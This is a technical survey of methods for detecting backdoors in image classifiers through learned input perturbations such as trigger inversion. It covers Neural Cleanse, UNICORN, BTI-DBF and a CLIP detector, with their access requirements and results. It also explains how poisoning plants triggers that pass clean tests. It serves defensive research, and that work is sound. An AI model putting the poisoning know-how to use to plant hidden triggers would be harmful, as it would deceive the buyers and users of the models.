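# Detecting backdoors with learned input perturbations: methods and the access they need

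## Backdoors, triggers and what an inspector can see

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a secret cue, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its user expects. The trigger may be a small patch on an image, a slight warp of the whole picture or a phrase in a text. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

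Training a large network is expensive, so companies and public bodies download finished networks, buy them, or pay someone else to do the training, which exposes them to backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a United States intelligence research programme on the subject, points out that such users can often see little or none of the training data. The inspector, meaning the person who checks a finished model for backdoors, then has only the model to examine. One family of detection methods needs only the model. The inspector optimises an input and infers from the model's response whether a backdoor exists.

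### How a sticker becomes a backdoor

The standard example is a traffic-sign model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 images of American road signs, classed as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They copied training images, pasted the square onto each sign at a matching scale, and relabeled the altered stop signs as "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the enlarged dataset, a technique called data poisoning. The network learns to associate a yellow square with "speed limit" in the same way it learns to associate an octagon with "stop".

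The finished model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The rate was slightly higher with two other stickers: 94.2% for a picture of a bomb and 93.7% for a picture of a flower. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Attackers most often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but an attacker who can edit the weights directly needs no data, and Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors built into the network's architecture. Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested a scenario in which a Swedish user unknowingly downloads a backdoored American traffic-sign model and retrains its last layers on Swedish signs. The retrained model reached 74.9% accuracy on clean images but only 61.6% on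 images with the trigger.

### Why clean tests miss it

A careful buyer tests a model on images the trainer never had and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. The yellow-square model would pass, since it averaged 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The flower version scored 90.2%. None of the test images carries a sticker, so the test measures only the behaviour the attacker took care to preserve. Adding more clean images would make the accuracy figure more precise but wouldn't expose the backdoor.

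The averages hide some damage. In the bomb version, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer with a cleanly trained copy of the model might have noticed the drop, but someone who outsourced the training has no such copy. In later experiments, the drop was even smaller. In *Neural Cleanse*, which describes a method for recovering triggers with gradients, Wang, Yao and colleagues poisoned a classifier for 43 types of German road sign, using a white square of 4 by 4 pixels as the trigger. Accuracy on clean images was 96.51%, against 96.83% for an unpoisoned model, while the trigger worked 97.40% of the time.

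There are too many possible stickers for an inspector to find the trigger by guessing, so these methods use optimisation. A 32-by-32 image allows about 55 million combinations of pattern and position for 4-by-4 stickers made of black and white pixels. Allowing colour and other sizes makes the number vastly larger.

### Writing a trigger down

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, write a patch trigger as

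x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the clean image and x′ the triggered one. The mask m is 1 at each pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern p holds the patch's colours. Multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the pixels under the patch and the rest of the image stays the same. The sum of the mask's values is the size of the trigger in pixels, which is 16 for a 4-by-4 square.

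Wang and colleagues let the mask take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. At 0.2, a pixel becomes one-fifth pattern and four-fifths original image. The mask can therefore represent faint, blended triggers, and the inspector can adjust it in small steps during a search, which a mask of zeros and ones does not allow.

A single mask and pattern describe a patch at a fixed place in the frame, which simplifies the running example, where the sticker moved and changed size with the sign. They describe a warp even less well, because each pixel's new value depends on its neighbours in that particular image. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a more general notation, T(x; τ), where T is any operation on the image and τ stands for its settings, such as the position of a patch or the strength of a blend.

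### Target labels and attack success rate

The attacker must also decide which label a triggered input should receive, the target label. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, express the choice as a function φ that turns the true label y into the target φ(y). Three strategies cover most of the literature:

- An all-to-one backdoor sends every class to the same label, so φ(y) = t. Any road sign with the sticker becomes, for instance, a stop sign.
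- An all-to-all backdoor gives each class its own target, usually the next label in the list. Gu and colleagues built one for handwritten digits in which a triggered 3 became a 4, and it mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images.
- A source-specific backdoor affects one class only. The stop sign that becomes a speed-limit sign belongs here.

Suppose a backdoor responds to a sticker only when it is on a stop sign. An inspector who had the exact sticker but tried it only on warning signs would see the model behave normally.

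Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target label:

ASR = (number of test inputs for which f(x′) = φ(y)) ÷ (number of test inputs)

where f(x′) is the label that the model gives to the triggered input. For a source-specific backdoor the natural count runs over the source class alone, as in the 90.3% of stop signs above.

Papers differ on whether the ASR of an all-to-one attack should include test images that already belong to the target class. These images count as successes even if the trigger does nothing. Some researchers drop them, while Popovic and colleagues keep them. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model and a trigger that has no effect, keeping them yields an ASR of about 10%. The choice matters less at the success rates most attackers aim for, which are 95% or more. A trigger that converts 95% of the other images scores 95.5%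 when the target-class images are kept.

### Three kinds of learned input

The inspector can learn a candidate trigger for the suspect model itself, a procedure known as trigger inversion. If a backdoor makes the model classify any sign with a certain sticker as a stop sign, one small change moves images of 42 different classes to the same label. Without a backdoor, moving them all should take a much larger change. So for each label, the inspector searches for the smallest mask and pattern that push clean images to it. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, that label is probably the attacker's target. Popovic and colleagues instead check whether the search finds any trigger with a very high ASR.

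Another approach is to prepare test inputs in advance, using other models. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained large collections of networks, half of them with backdoors. They then optimised a few artificial images together with a small classifier that labels a network "clean" or "backdoored" based on its outputs on those images. To check a suspect network, the inspector sends it the same fixed images and runs the classifier on its outputs. This requires no search on the suspect network, so the check takes only a handful of queries, each consisting of one input and its output.

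The learned input can also be a prompt that adapts the suspect model to a different task. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) shrink an image from an unrelated dataset and surround it with a frame of adjustable pixels. They optimise the frame so that the suspect model classifies the unrelated images as accurately as possible. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, might have to sort photographs of animals and vehicles. They hypothesise that a backdoor distorts the boundaries between a model's classes and makes this adaptation harder, so they treat poor accuracy on the new task as evidence of a backdoor.

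These approaches give the inspector different kinds of evidence. Anyone with access to the model can test a candidate trigger by pasting it onto fresh images and counting how often it works. The litmus images and the prompt yield a verdict that depends on how other models behaved, and nobody can check that verdict by inspecting a trigger. But a working trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. Popovic and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger with a high attack success rate may expose an accidental weakness, and Reese and colleagues found such "natural" trojans in models that nobody had tampered with.

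Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running any inputs through the model. Run-time filters check each input to a deployed model and try to block those that carry a trigger.

### Gradients, scores or labels

Optimising an input means repeatedly changing it to bring the model's output closer to a goal. How hard this is depends on what the model returns.

With gradient access, which normally requires the weights, the inspector can differentiate the output with respect to the input. One backward pass computes how a small change to each input value would affect the probability of a chosen label. For a 32-by-32 colour image, this gives the inspector the best direction in which to adjust all 3,072 values.

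Score access means that the inspector sees only the probability given to each class. Suppose the model assigns a stop sign probabilities of 0.97 for "stop", 0.02 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "warning". If a trial patch raises "speed limit" to 0.05, it has moved the prediction toward that class. The scores don't show which pixels were responsible, and testing all 3,072 values one by one would take thousands of queries for a single step. Methods at this level therefore use random trials to estimate how to change the patch.

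Label access gives the inspector even less information, only the predicted class. In the same example, the model returns "stop" before and after the change, so the inspector can't see the progress. Guo, Li and Liu (2021) note in *AEVA* that the usual ways of estimating a gradient from labels work only close to a decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. A stop sign with a random patch is rarely near one. They argue that the setting is still realistic, since models in embedded devices and cloud services may return only a label.

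### What else the inspector may have

Besides access to the model, most methods need clean samples, which are inputs that the inspector knows to be free of triggers. Guo and colleagues assume 40 images per class, or 1,720 for the German road signs. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) describe a clean set as a standard assumption in the field. It is not always necessary, though. Dong and colleagues also tested a version of their method that replaces the clean images with synthetic ones.

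Reference models are harder to supply. They are clean and backdoored models from which a detector can learn to tell the two apart. Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks for each dataset, whereas Huang and colleagues needed about 20. Popovic and colleagues rule out reference models because a developer who receives one model from a vendor may lack the resources or expertise to train others.

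Prior knowledge also saves work. An inspector who knows that the trigger is a patch can search only among patches, but may then miss a warp. Popovic and colleagues take a middle position and assume the inspector knows a few general templates (patches, blends, filters, warps) but none of the details. Knowing the target label would help even more, but the inspector rarely knows it. An all-to-one backdoor on the 43 German signs requires 43 searches, one per label. A source-specific backdoor could link any of 1,806 ordered pairs of labels.

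Finally, the query budget can rule out a method that works in principle, because a vendor may charge for each query or limit how many a client can send. The literature is weak here, as Abad and colleagues found that papers almost never report running time, memory use or computing requirements.

Researchers often describe an inspector's access as "black-box", but they disagree on what the term means. Dong and colleagues use it for score access and Guo and colleagues for label access. Huang and colleagues use it for score access plus clean samples and reference models, while Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepInspect*, apply it to a method that Dong and colleagues say still needs gradients. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), which presents a run-time filter, defines a "strict" black-box setting that also excludes clean samples and any knowledge of the trigger. An inspector who has the weights but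 not the training data works in a white-box setting in Guo and colleagues' usage, but a grey-box setting in that of Abad and colleagues. To avoid this confusion, the rest of this report uses the terms gradient access, score access and label access instead of "black-box".

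## Recovering a trigger with gradients

Most trigger inversion methods build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each label, it uses gradient descent to find the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images. This requires the model's weights and some clean images.

### Why one label becomes easy to reach

A backdoor lets a small change to an image switch the classifier's output to the target label. In the German traffic-sign classifier, the attacker's white square does this for nearly every image by changing 16 pixels, so the smallest change that works as well is at most 16 pixels. For a label without a backdoor, the smallest such change should be much larger.

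Wang and colleagues write the premise roughly as

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i), for every other label i

Here δ(t) is the size of the smallest change that moves all images to the target label t, and |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger. The left-hand inequality follows almost directly from the definition of a trigger. The right-hand one assumes that the attacker chose a small trigger to avoid notice and that moving images between classes in a clean model takes a large change. If either assumption is wrong, the outlier test described below can fail.

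### The search for one label

For a candidate label t, the inspector looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

L(m, p) = average over clean images of [−log P(t | x′)] + λ · |m|

where x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p is the patched image and P(t | x′) is the probability the model gives to label t. The first term is the cross-entropy. It is about 0.69 when the model gives t a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The second term penalises large patches, because |m| is the size of the mask (its L1 norm).

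The weight λ balances the two. If it is too large, the mask shrinks to nothing and no image changes label, and if it is too small, the patch spreads over the whole picture. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images are classified as t once the trigger is added, though they report that detection isn't sensitive to the exact percentage. Every candidate trigger then works about equally well, so the labels can be compared by trigger size.

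Each step of the search pastes the current patch onto a batch of clean images, computes the loss, and adjusts the mask and pattern slightly to lower it. The optimiser is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. When the patch stops improving, the inspector records its size and starts again with the next label.

Nothing in this procedure requires the inspector to interpret a weight or an activation. The model is simply a function from images to probabilities, and any other function with the same inputs and outputs would give the same answer. But the inspector has to know how that function slopes. Write g for the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the patched image. For a single image and colour channel, the chain rule gives

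gradient for the pattern = m · g

gradient for the mask = (p − x) · g + λ

The inspector already has everything here except g. Computing g exactly requires gradient access, so gradient-free versions of the search have to estimate it from many queries.

### The outlier test

After one run per label, the inspector has a list of mask sizes and must decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. The anomaly index measures this:

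anomaly index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 scales it to match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large masks because a label that is hard to reach isn't a sign of a backdoor.

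As an example with invented numbers, suppose the searches on a ten-class model end with masks of 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels.

1. The median is 97.5, halfway between 95 and 100.
2. The distances from the median range from 2.5 to 77.5, and their median is 12.5.
3. Multiplying 12.5 by 1.4826 gives about 18.5.
4. The smallest mask lies 77.5 pixels below the median, so its index is 77.5 ÷ 18.5, or about 4.2.

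That index is well above 2, so the inspector would report a backdoor and name the label with the 20-pixel mask as its target. The next smallest mask, at 80 pixels, has an index of 0.9. With these numbers, the cut-off is about 60 pixels.

Medians work well here because one extreme value barely moves them. The ordinary standard deviation of the same ten sizes is about 28, largely because of the 20-pixel mask, so that mask would be only about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean.

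### What the first tests found

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models. They poisoned four themselves: a classifier for handwritten digits, the traffic-sign model, and two face recognisers, one for 65 people and one for 1,283. The trigger in these four was a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two models, from an earlier study, were face recognisers with 2,622 labels. Their triggers covered 7% of the image and had been designed to excite particular neurons.

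All six models had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean version of each stayed below 2. The method was less precise about which label was the target. In the 1,283-person model it flagged the true target and 23 clean labels, and in one of the 2,622-label models it flagged one clean label. Some false positives are expected with so many labels. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution exactly, about 2.3% of clean labels, or roughly 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the cut-off by chance.

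The recovered patches resembled the attackers' squares in the four poisoned models. They appeared in the same corner and were usually a little smaller:

| Model | Original trigger (mask size) | Recovered trigger (mask size) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, neuron-targeted square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
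| Faces, neuron-targeted watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the last two models, the recovered patch looked different from the original and sat elsewhere in the image, but it still worked. All the recovered triggers had success rates above 97.5%. A recovered trigger is therefore good evidence that a shortcut exists, but it may not look much like the attacker's trigger. It may also be only one of several triggers in the model. When the researchers planted nine white squares for the same traffic-sign label, a single run found one of them.

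A recovered trigger can help repair a model even if it doesn't exactly match the original. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the traffic-sign model's training data, pasted the recovered trigger onto a fifth of those images while keeping the correct labels, and retrained the model for one pass over this set. The original trigger's success rate fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, and the model's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

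Six models are a small sample, and the researchers built four of them with the small, fixed patches that the objective favours. Later groups tested Neural Cleanse on far more models and got much more mixed results.

### How the cost grows

The method runs one search per label, so its running time rises in proportion to the number of labels. On one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label for the 1,283-person face recogniser, or 5.2 hours in total. Searching all the labels of the more complicated 2,622-label models could take up to 17 days.

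To reduce computing time, they stopped most of the searches early. The ranking of labels by mask size is already fairly stable after about ten iterations, and later iterations mostly refine the patches. They paused every search at that point and finished only those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and for 100 random labels, which they used to estimate the normal spread. The 1,283-person scan then took 1.3 hours, and the anomaly index was 3.92 instead of 3.91.

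Searching every pair of source and target labels for a source-specific backdoor multiplies the running time by the number of labels. For the 1,283-person model, the search would take about nine months instead of 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues detected a source-specific backdoor this way in the digit model, which has only ten classes. They suggested a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the extra computation but did not test it.

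Trigger inversion remains in use. Reese and colleagues call it computationally intensive but "arguably the most successful approach" in their programme's competitions, especially in the later phases, when the models were larger.

### Getting the search unstuck

In the two gradient formulas above, the pattern's gradient is multiplied by the mask, so the pattern barely changes wherever the mask is close to zero. Where the pattern matches the image, p − x is close to zero, and the mask's gradient is little more than the constant pressure to shrink. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trace the method's poor triggers to this multiplication in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. They plotted the loss around a solution and found many local optima, where every small step makes the patch worse even though a much better patch exists further away.

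In an example from Tao and colleagues, the goal was a patch that makes a clean classifier label planes as dogs. The classifier was for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, many of them faintly, and reached a success rate of 66%. The faint changes could not simply be deleted, because the success rate dropped quickly once the patch was down to about 150 pixels. Tao and colleagues' own method needed 39 pixels and reached 83%.

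They do away with the mask. Each colour value in the image gets two adjustable numbers, b to brighten it and d to darken it:

x′ = clip( x + 255 · ½(tanh b + 1) − 255 · ½(tanh d + 1) )

The tanh function is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1, so ½(tanh b + 1) levels off at 0 and 1. "Clip" keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values. A pixel can settle at "no change" or "full change" on the flat ends of the curve, and the search can still move it back. A single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening would be unsuitable because "no change" would lie on the steepest part of the curve, where the search rarely settles. The size penalty sums similar tanh terms over all the pixels instead of using |m|.

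Neural Cleanse and the new search were both used to find patches between eight pairs of classes in ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Neural Cleanse took about nine minutes per pair, altered more than 25,000 of roughly 50,000 pixels and succeeded on 42% of unseen images on average. The new search took less than five minutes per pair, altered between 432 and 822 pixels and succeeded on 62%.

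These eight searches ran on a clean network, so they measure the quality of the optimiser but provide little evidence about detection. To test detection, Tao and colleagues used 300 models from the competitions that Reese and colleagues organised. When they put their optimiser into K-arm, an existing scanner built on Neural Cleanse, its accuracy rose by 2% from close to 90%. One likely reason for the modest gain is that the verdict depends on the gap in patch size between the target label and innocent labels, and a better optimiser finds smaller patches for both. In a separate test, the new search flagged four models with warped triggers that Neural Cleanse had missed.

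Another remedy is to start the search from a better pattern. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) found that the pattern in Neural Cleanse barely moves from its random starting point, and that the search can settle on a genuine feature of the target class, such as the wings of an aeroplane, instead of the trigger. Their method starts from a universal adversarial perturbation, a single layer of noise that changes the model's prediction on most images it is added to.

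To build this noise for a label t, the method starts from zero and goes through the clean images one by one. If the model does not yet assign t to an image with the current noise added, the method adds the smallest further change that would produce that label, keeping the total noise within a size limit. The aim is noise that produces t on at least 60% of the images. The method then splits the noise into a mask and a pattern and refines both for up to 500 steps, using a loss that also favors patched images that look like the originals. In a backdoored model, the noise tends to exploit the attacker's shortcut. For one CIFAR-10 model, the final mask had a size of 4.49 for the target label and an average size of 53.76 for the others.

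Xu and colleagues tested their method and Neural Cleanse on 175 backdoored models and 65 clean ones. According to their tables, their method detected 171 of the backdoored models and Neural Cleanse detected 148, although their conclusion gives the first figure as 157 of 160. Neither method raised a false alarm on the clean models. Fifteen of the 23 additional detections come from a single attack, in which the trigger changes with every image. Neural Cleanse detected none of these backdoors. On ordinary poisoned patches the two methods were close, with 142 and 137 detections out of 145.

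Universal Soldier was also faster than Neural Cleanse, taking 267 seconds per model instead of 1,154 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The comparison isn't quite even, because Neural Cleanse used the entire training set, while Universal Soldier built its noise from only 500 images.

### How few clean images are enough

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues also used the whole training set in the search, which few inspectors have. They repeated the detection with half of the test images and again separated all six backdoored models from the clean ones. For the 65-person face recogniser, this meant 325 images, or five per person.

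*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Ren Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a data-limited detector that uses only two to five images per class. For each label k, the detector computes a shared patch that changes the prediction for every image outside class k but not for images in class k. It also computes individual patches, each of which changes the prediction for a single image to k. If k is the attacker's target, the shared and individual patches should all exploit the same shortcut, and the network should process them similarly.

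The detector checks this by comparing, for each image, the activations of the network's next-to-last layer under the shared patch with those under the individual patch. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. The similarities cluster near 1 for the target label and scatter around 0 for other labels. The detector does not use patch size as evidence, so the trigger does not have to be smaller than the patches for other labels.

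On 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks, this detector correctly classified 82 of the backdoored networks and 84 of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse correctly classified 48 and 54, with false alarms on the other 31 clean networks. Its results were far worse than in the original Neural Cleanse experiments. It can perform badly when poorly configured, so some of the difference may come from how each group set it up.

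The same researchers built a data-free detector, which needs no clean images. It starts from random noise and alters it to make the next-to-last layer respond as strongly as possible, with a penalty on the size of the altered area. The objective is

maximise Σ wᵢ · rᵢ(x′) − λ · |m|

where rᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and the weights wᵢ, which are never negative and add up to 1, let the search concentrate on the neurons that respond most. The detector then measures how much each label's raw score has risen between the original noise and the altered version. In a backdoored network, the target's score rises far more than the rest. Because the search has no candidate label, there is no need to repeat it for each class.

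Ren Wang and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 using only noise, on ten backdoored and ten clean networks for each of two datasets. When the trigger succeeded only 30% of the time, its AUROC was only 0.70, compared with 0.82 for the data-limited version.

Both detectors make up for missing images by using closer access to the network than Neural Cleanse needs. The data-limited detector optimises its patches from the outputs and uses activations only to decide whether the network has a backdoor, while the data-free detector uses activations during the search and decides from the outputs. Neither would work on a system that exposed only its outputs and their gradients.

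### Fixing the size and measuring success

Neural Cleanse holds the success rate at 99% and compares the sizes of the input changes needed for each label. An inspector can instead limit the change to the same size for every label and see which label it works for.

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, do this starting from one clean image. With so little data, an ordinary gradient search tends to produce adversarial noise, a faint texture that fools the model on that one image but tells the inspector little about the backdoor. Their method, SmoothInv, blurs the model's response first. It makes 40 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's predictions:

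G(x) = (1/40) · Σ F(x + noiseᵢ)

where F(x) is the list of probabilities the model returns. Quirks that depend on exact pixel values tend to cancel out in the average, while a backdoor that survives the noise still affects it. The inspector then adjusts the image for 400 steps to raise the averaged probability of the label t, within a fixed limit on the total change. There is no mask and no λ to tune.

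The researchers took the perturbation learned from one image, added it to other images and counted how often it produced the target label. They compared the methods on four backdoored classifiers, telling each method the target label and giving it a single image:

| Trigger | Attacker's own trigger | Neural Cleanse | Search without smoothing | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 88.0% |
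| Square, 30 by 30 pixels | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Pattern of 9 pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| Single pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

For the two smallest triggers, a plain search within a fixed limit achieved most of the improvement without smoothing, so a good part of the gain seems to come from dropping the mask and its penalty. Smoothing helped more with the polygon and the large square.

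When the target label is unknown, Sun and Kolter run the search for each label using only one image, then check which perturbation also works on other images. This identified the correct label in all four classifiers. They did not test clean models and left detection to future work, so their results show that a single image can reveal a trigger in a model known to have one, but not how often the method would flag a clean model.

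*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) turned the same reversal into a full detector. It examines versions of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it with short texts, after an outside firm has adapted them to a customer's task. In this form of adaptation, the firm trains only a small add-on network, which adjusts the texts to suit each picture and can contain the backdoor. For each candidate label, the detector learns a layer of noise that changes no pixel value by more than 4 out of 255, optimizing it to increase the gap between that label's score and the highest score among the other labels.

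The search makes a single pass of about 32 steps over 1,000 unlabelled photographs unrelated to the customer's task. A label is more suspicious if it has a high success rate on further images and a low loss during the search. The inspector converts each measure into standard deviations from the average across labels, combines the two, standardises the result again and flags the model if any label scores 2 or more.

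CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models, ten clean and 40 backdoored, with an AUROC of 0.973. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and the method of Tao and colleagues had one of 0.687. Both methods favour triggers that alter few pixels, whereas several of the attacks spread a faint change over the whole image. CLIP-Inspector was also faster, taking less than an hour to search 50 labels on one Nvidia A100 GPU, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for the method of Tao and colleagues.

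Jindal and colleagues made the task easier by always including the true target among those 50 labels. An inspector who knows nothing about the target would have to scan every label the model can output. Using 500 photographs instead of 1,000 lowered the success rate of the recovered triggers by 5–10%, and using 100 lowered it by 50–60%.

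## Searching for triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that work on every image. If the attacker's trigger is a warp or a colour filter, no single mask and pattern can reproduce it, so a better optimiser won't help.

In the formula x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p, each pixel of x′ depends on x only at the same position, whereas a warp takes each pixel's value from a neighbouring position.

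The mask formula also can't reproduce a filter that raises contrast. Suppose two images have brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6 at the same pixel, and the filter changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, which doubles the gap. The mask formula multiplies that gap by 1 − m, which is never more than 1, so it can't widen it.

Blending is a milder problem because the mask can represent it, but the size penalty pushes the search away from it. Mixing a picture into a whole 32-by-32 image at 20% strength takes a mask of size about 205, compared with 16 for a 4-by-4 sticker.

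### Triggers that change the whole image

Most tests of the wider searches use some of these triggers:

- A warping trigger, such as WaNet, shifts pixels along a smooth field so that lines bend slightly. The changes follow the outlines of objects and are hard to see.
- A filter trigger recolours the picture, as an Instagram filter does.
- A quantisation trigger, such as BppAttack, rounds colours to fewer levels. At 5 bits per colour there are 32 levels instead of the usual 256.
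- A sample-specific trigger is a different pattern for each image.

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao et al., 2023) tested Neural Cleanse on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. It classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch that worked on every class. Its accuracy was 65% for warps, and 55% and 45% for two Instagram filters, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one model with a warp trigger, the recovered patch was so large that it looked no different from the natural features of the target class. A patch that large is not evidence of a backdoor, because pasting a cat onto any photograph will make even a clean classifier label it "cat".

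According to Cheng and colleagues, gradient searches can miss triggers because the gradients from a clean image tend to point toward the large region of ordinary target-class images and away from the small, isolated region of triggered ones. Reese and colleagues report that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs, which makes the trigger easier for a gradient search to find. A search confined to small patches can't benefit from this because it never gets close to a warped image.

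### Learning the transformation

A change that spreads over every pixel may be small and fixed in some other description of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, therefore write a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t )

Here φ converts the image from pixels into another representation, the mask m and pattern t overwrite part of that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back to pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula, with t in place of p.

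The inspector doesn't know φ, so the method learns it. One neural network, P, stands in for φ and a second, Q, for its inverse. Both are U-Nets, a standard design for turning one image into another. For each candidate label, gradient descent adjusts P, Q, m and t together until the altered images receive that label. Networks this flexible could simply repaint every image as a member of the target class, so the search has four constraints:

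- Q must undo P, with an error below 0.01.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The altered image must score above 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.
- A small share of the model's activations must be enough to produce the target label, whatever else is in the picture.

The last constraint relies on a backdoor trigger overriding the rest of the image. The method learns a second mask that selects about 10% of the activations in the last convolutional layer, where the network has finished extracting visual features. It takes those activations from an altered image, fills in the rest from a different clean image, and requires the model to predict the target label. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this idea on a model with a patch backdoor, and the model still predicted the target 95.32% of the time when they took the remaining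 activations from 100 random clean images.

UNICORN was tested against eight attacks on nine network architectures, using ten clean images per class to search for triggers. The recovered triggers succeeded on 95.60% of unseen images on average, with little variation between kinds of trigger, from 93.92% for quantisation to 96.55% for filters. In a comparison on a single architecture, Neural Cleanse's triggers succeeded 92.40% of the time for a patch but only 61.90% for a warp and 55.83% for quantisation. UNICORN's triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time for all three.

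Those success rates come from models known to contain a backdoor. For detection, UNICORN flags a model if the recovered trigger for any label succeeds more than 90% of the time, with no comparison of sizes between labels. The detection test covered three attacks, each with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Filter | 52.5% | 97.5% |
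| Warp | 67.5% | 92.5% |

Each method raised one false alarm on the clean models. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

The gains depend on both the learned transformation and the constraint on activations. Without the constraint, the average success rate on one architecture fell from 94.25% to 64.56%. Adding the constraint to Neural Cleanse, which has no such transformation, only raised its accuracy on the filter trigger from 52.5% to 55.0%.

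### Dropping the scan over labels

UNICORN still needs one search per label. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, which avoids the per-label search by first identifying the features that the model uses to classify clean images correctly. It then treats the remaining features as possible backdoor features.

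Write a(x) for the features that the convolutional layers extract from an image, and b for the final layers that turn features into a prediction. The first step looks for a mask m over the features, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

L( b(a(x) · m), y ) − L( b(a(x) · (1 − m)), y )

where y is the image's true label and L is the cross-entropy. The first term is small when the selected features are enough for a correct prediction. The second has a minus sign, so the objective also favours a remainder that leads to wrong predictions.

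In the second step, the inspector trains a generator, a network that takes a clean image and returns an altered one. The generator must keep the selected features close to their original values and change the remaining features as much as possible, within a limit on how much the image itself may change. The inspector then feeds the altered images to the model and takes the most common prediction as the target label. Neither step uses a candidate label, so one run covers all classes. Because the generator can alter each image differently, it can imitate a sample-specific trigger.

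A run took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time. To measure reliability, Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten models per attack, each with a different target, and ran every method five times on each model. These are the shares of runs that named the correct target:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 96% | 100% |
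| Warp | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| Sample-specific | 18% | 18% | 100% |
| Quantisation | 16% | 34% | 98% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. All these models had backdoors, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

BTI-DBF used 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), and its paper also reports promising results with 1%. The inspector must also choose which layer's features to separate. The success rate on sample-specific triggers fell from 100% at the last convolutional layer to 16% two layers earlier.

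### Building the search from known attacks

Cheng and colleagues take their approach from computer security, where analysts study a captured attack and then write a scanner for others like it. Their system, BEAGLE, works in three steps:

1. An analyst obtains a few backdoored models, with ten triggered images and 100 clean images for each. An optimisation splits every triggered image into a clean image and a trigger. It relies on a GAN, a network trained to generate realistic pictures, to reconstruct the clean part.
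2. The system groups similar triggers and records the typical range of their properties, such as size and position.
3. When an inspector scans a new model, the search includes a penalty on candidate triggers that fall outside those ranges.

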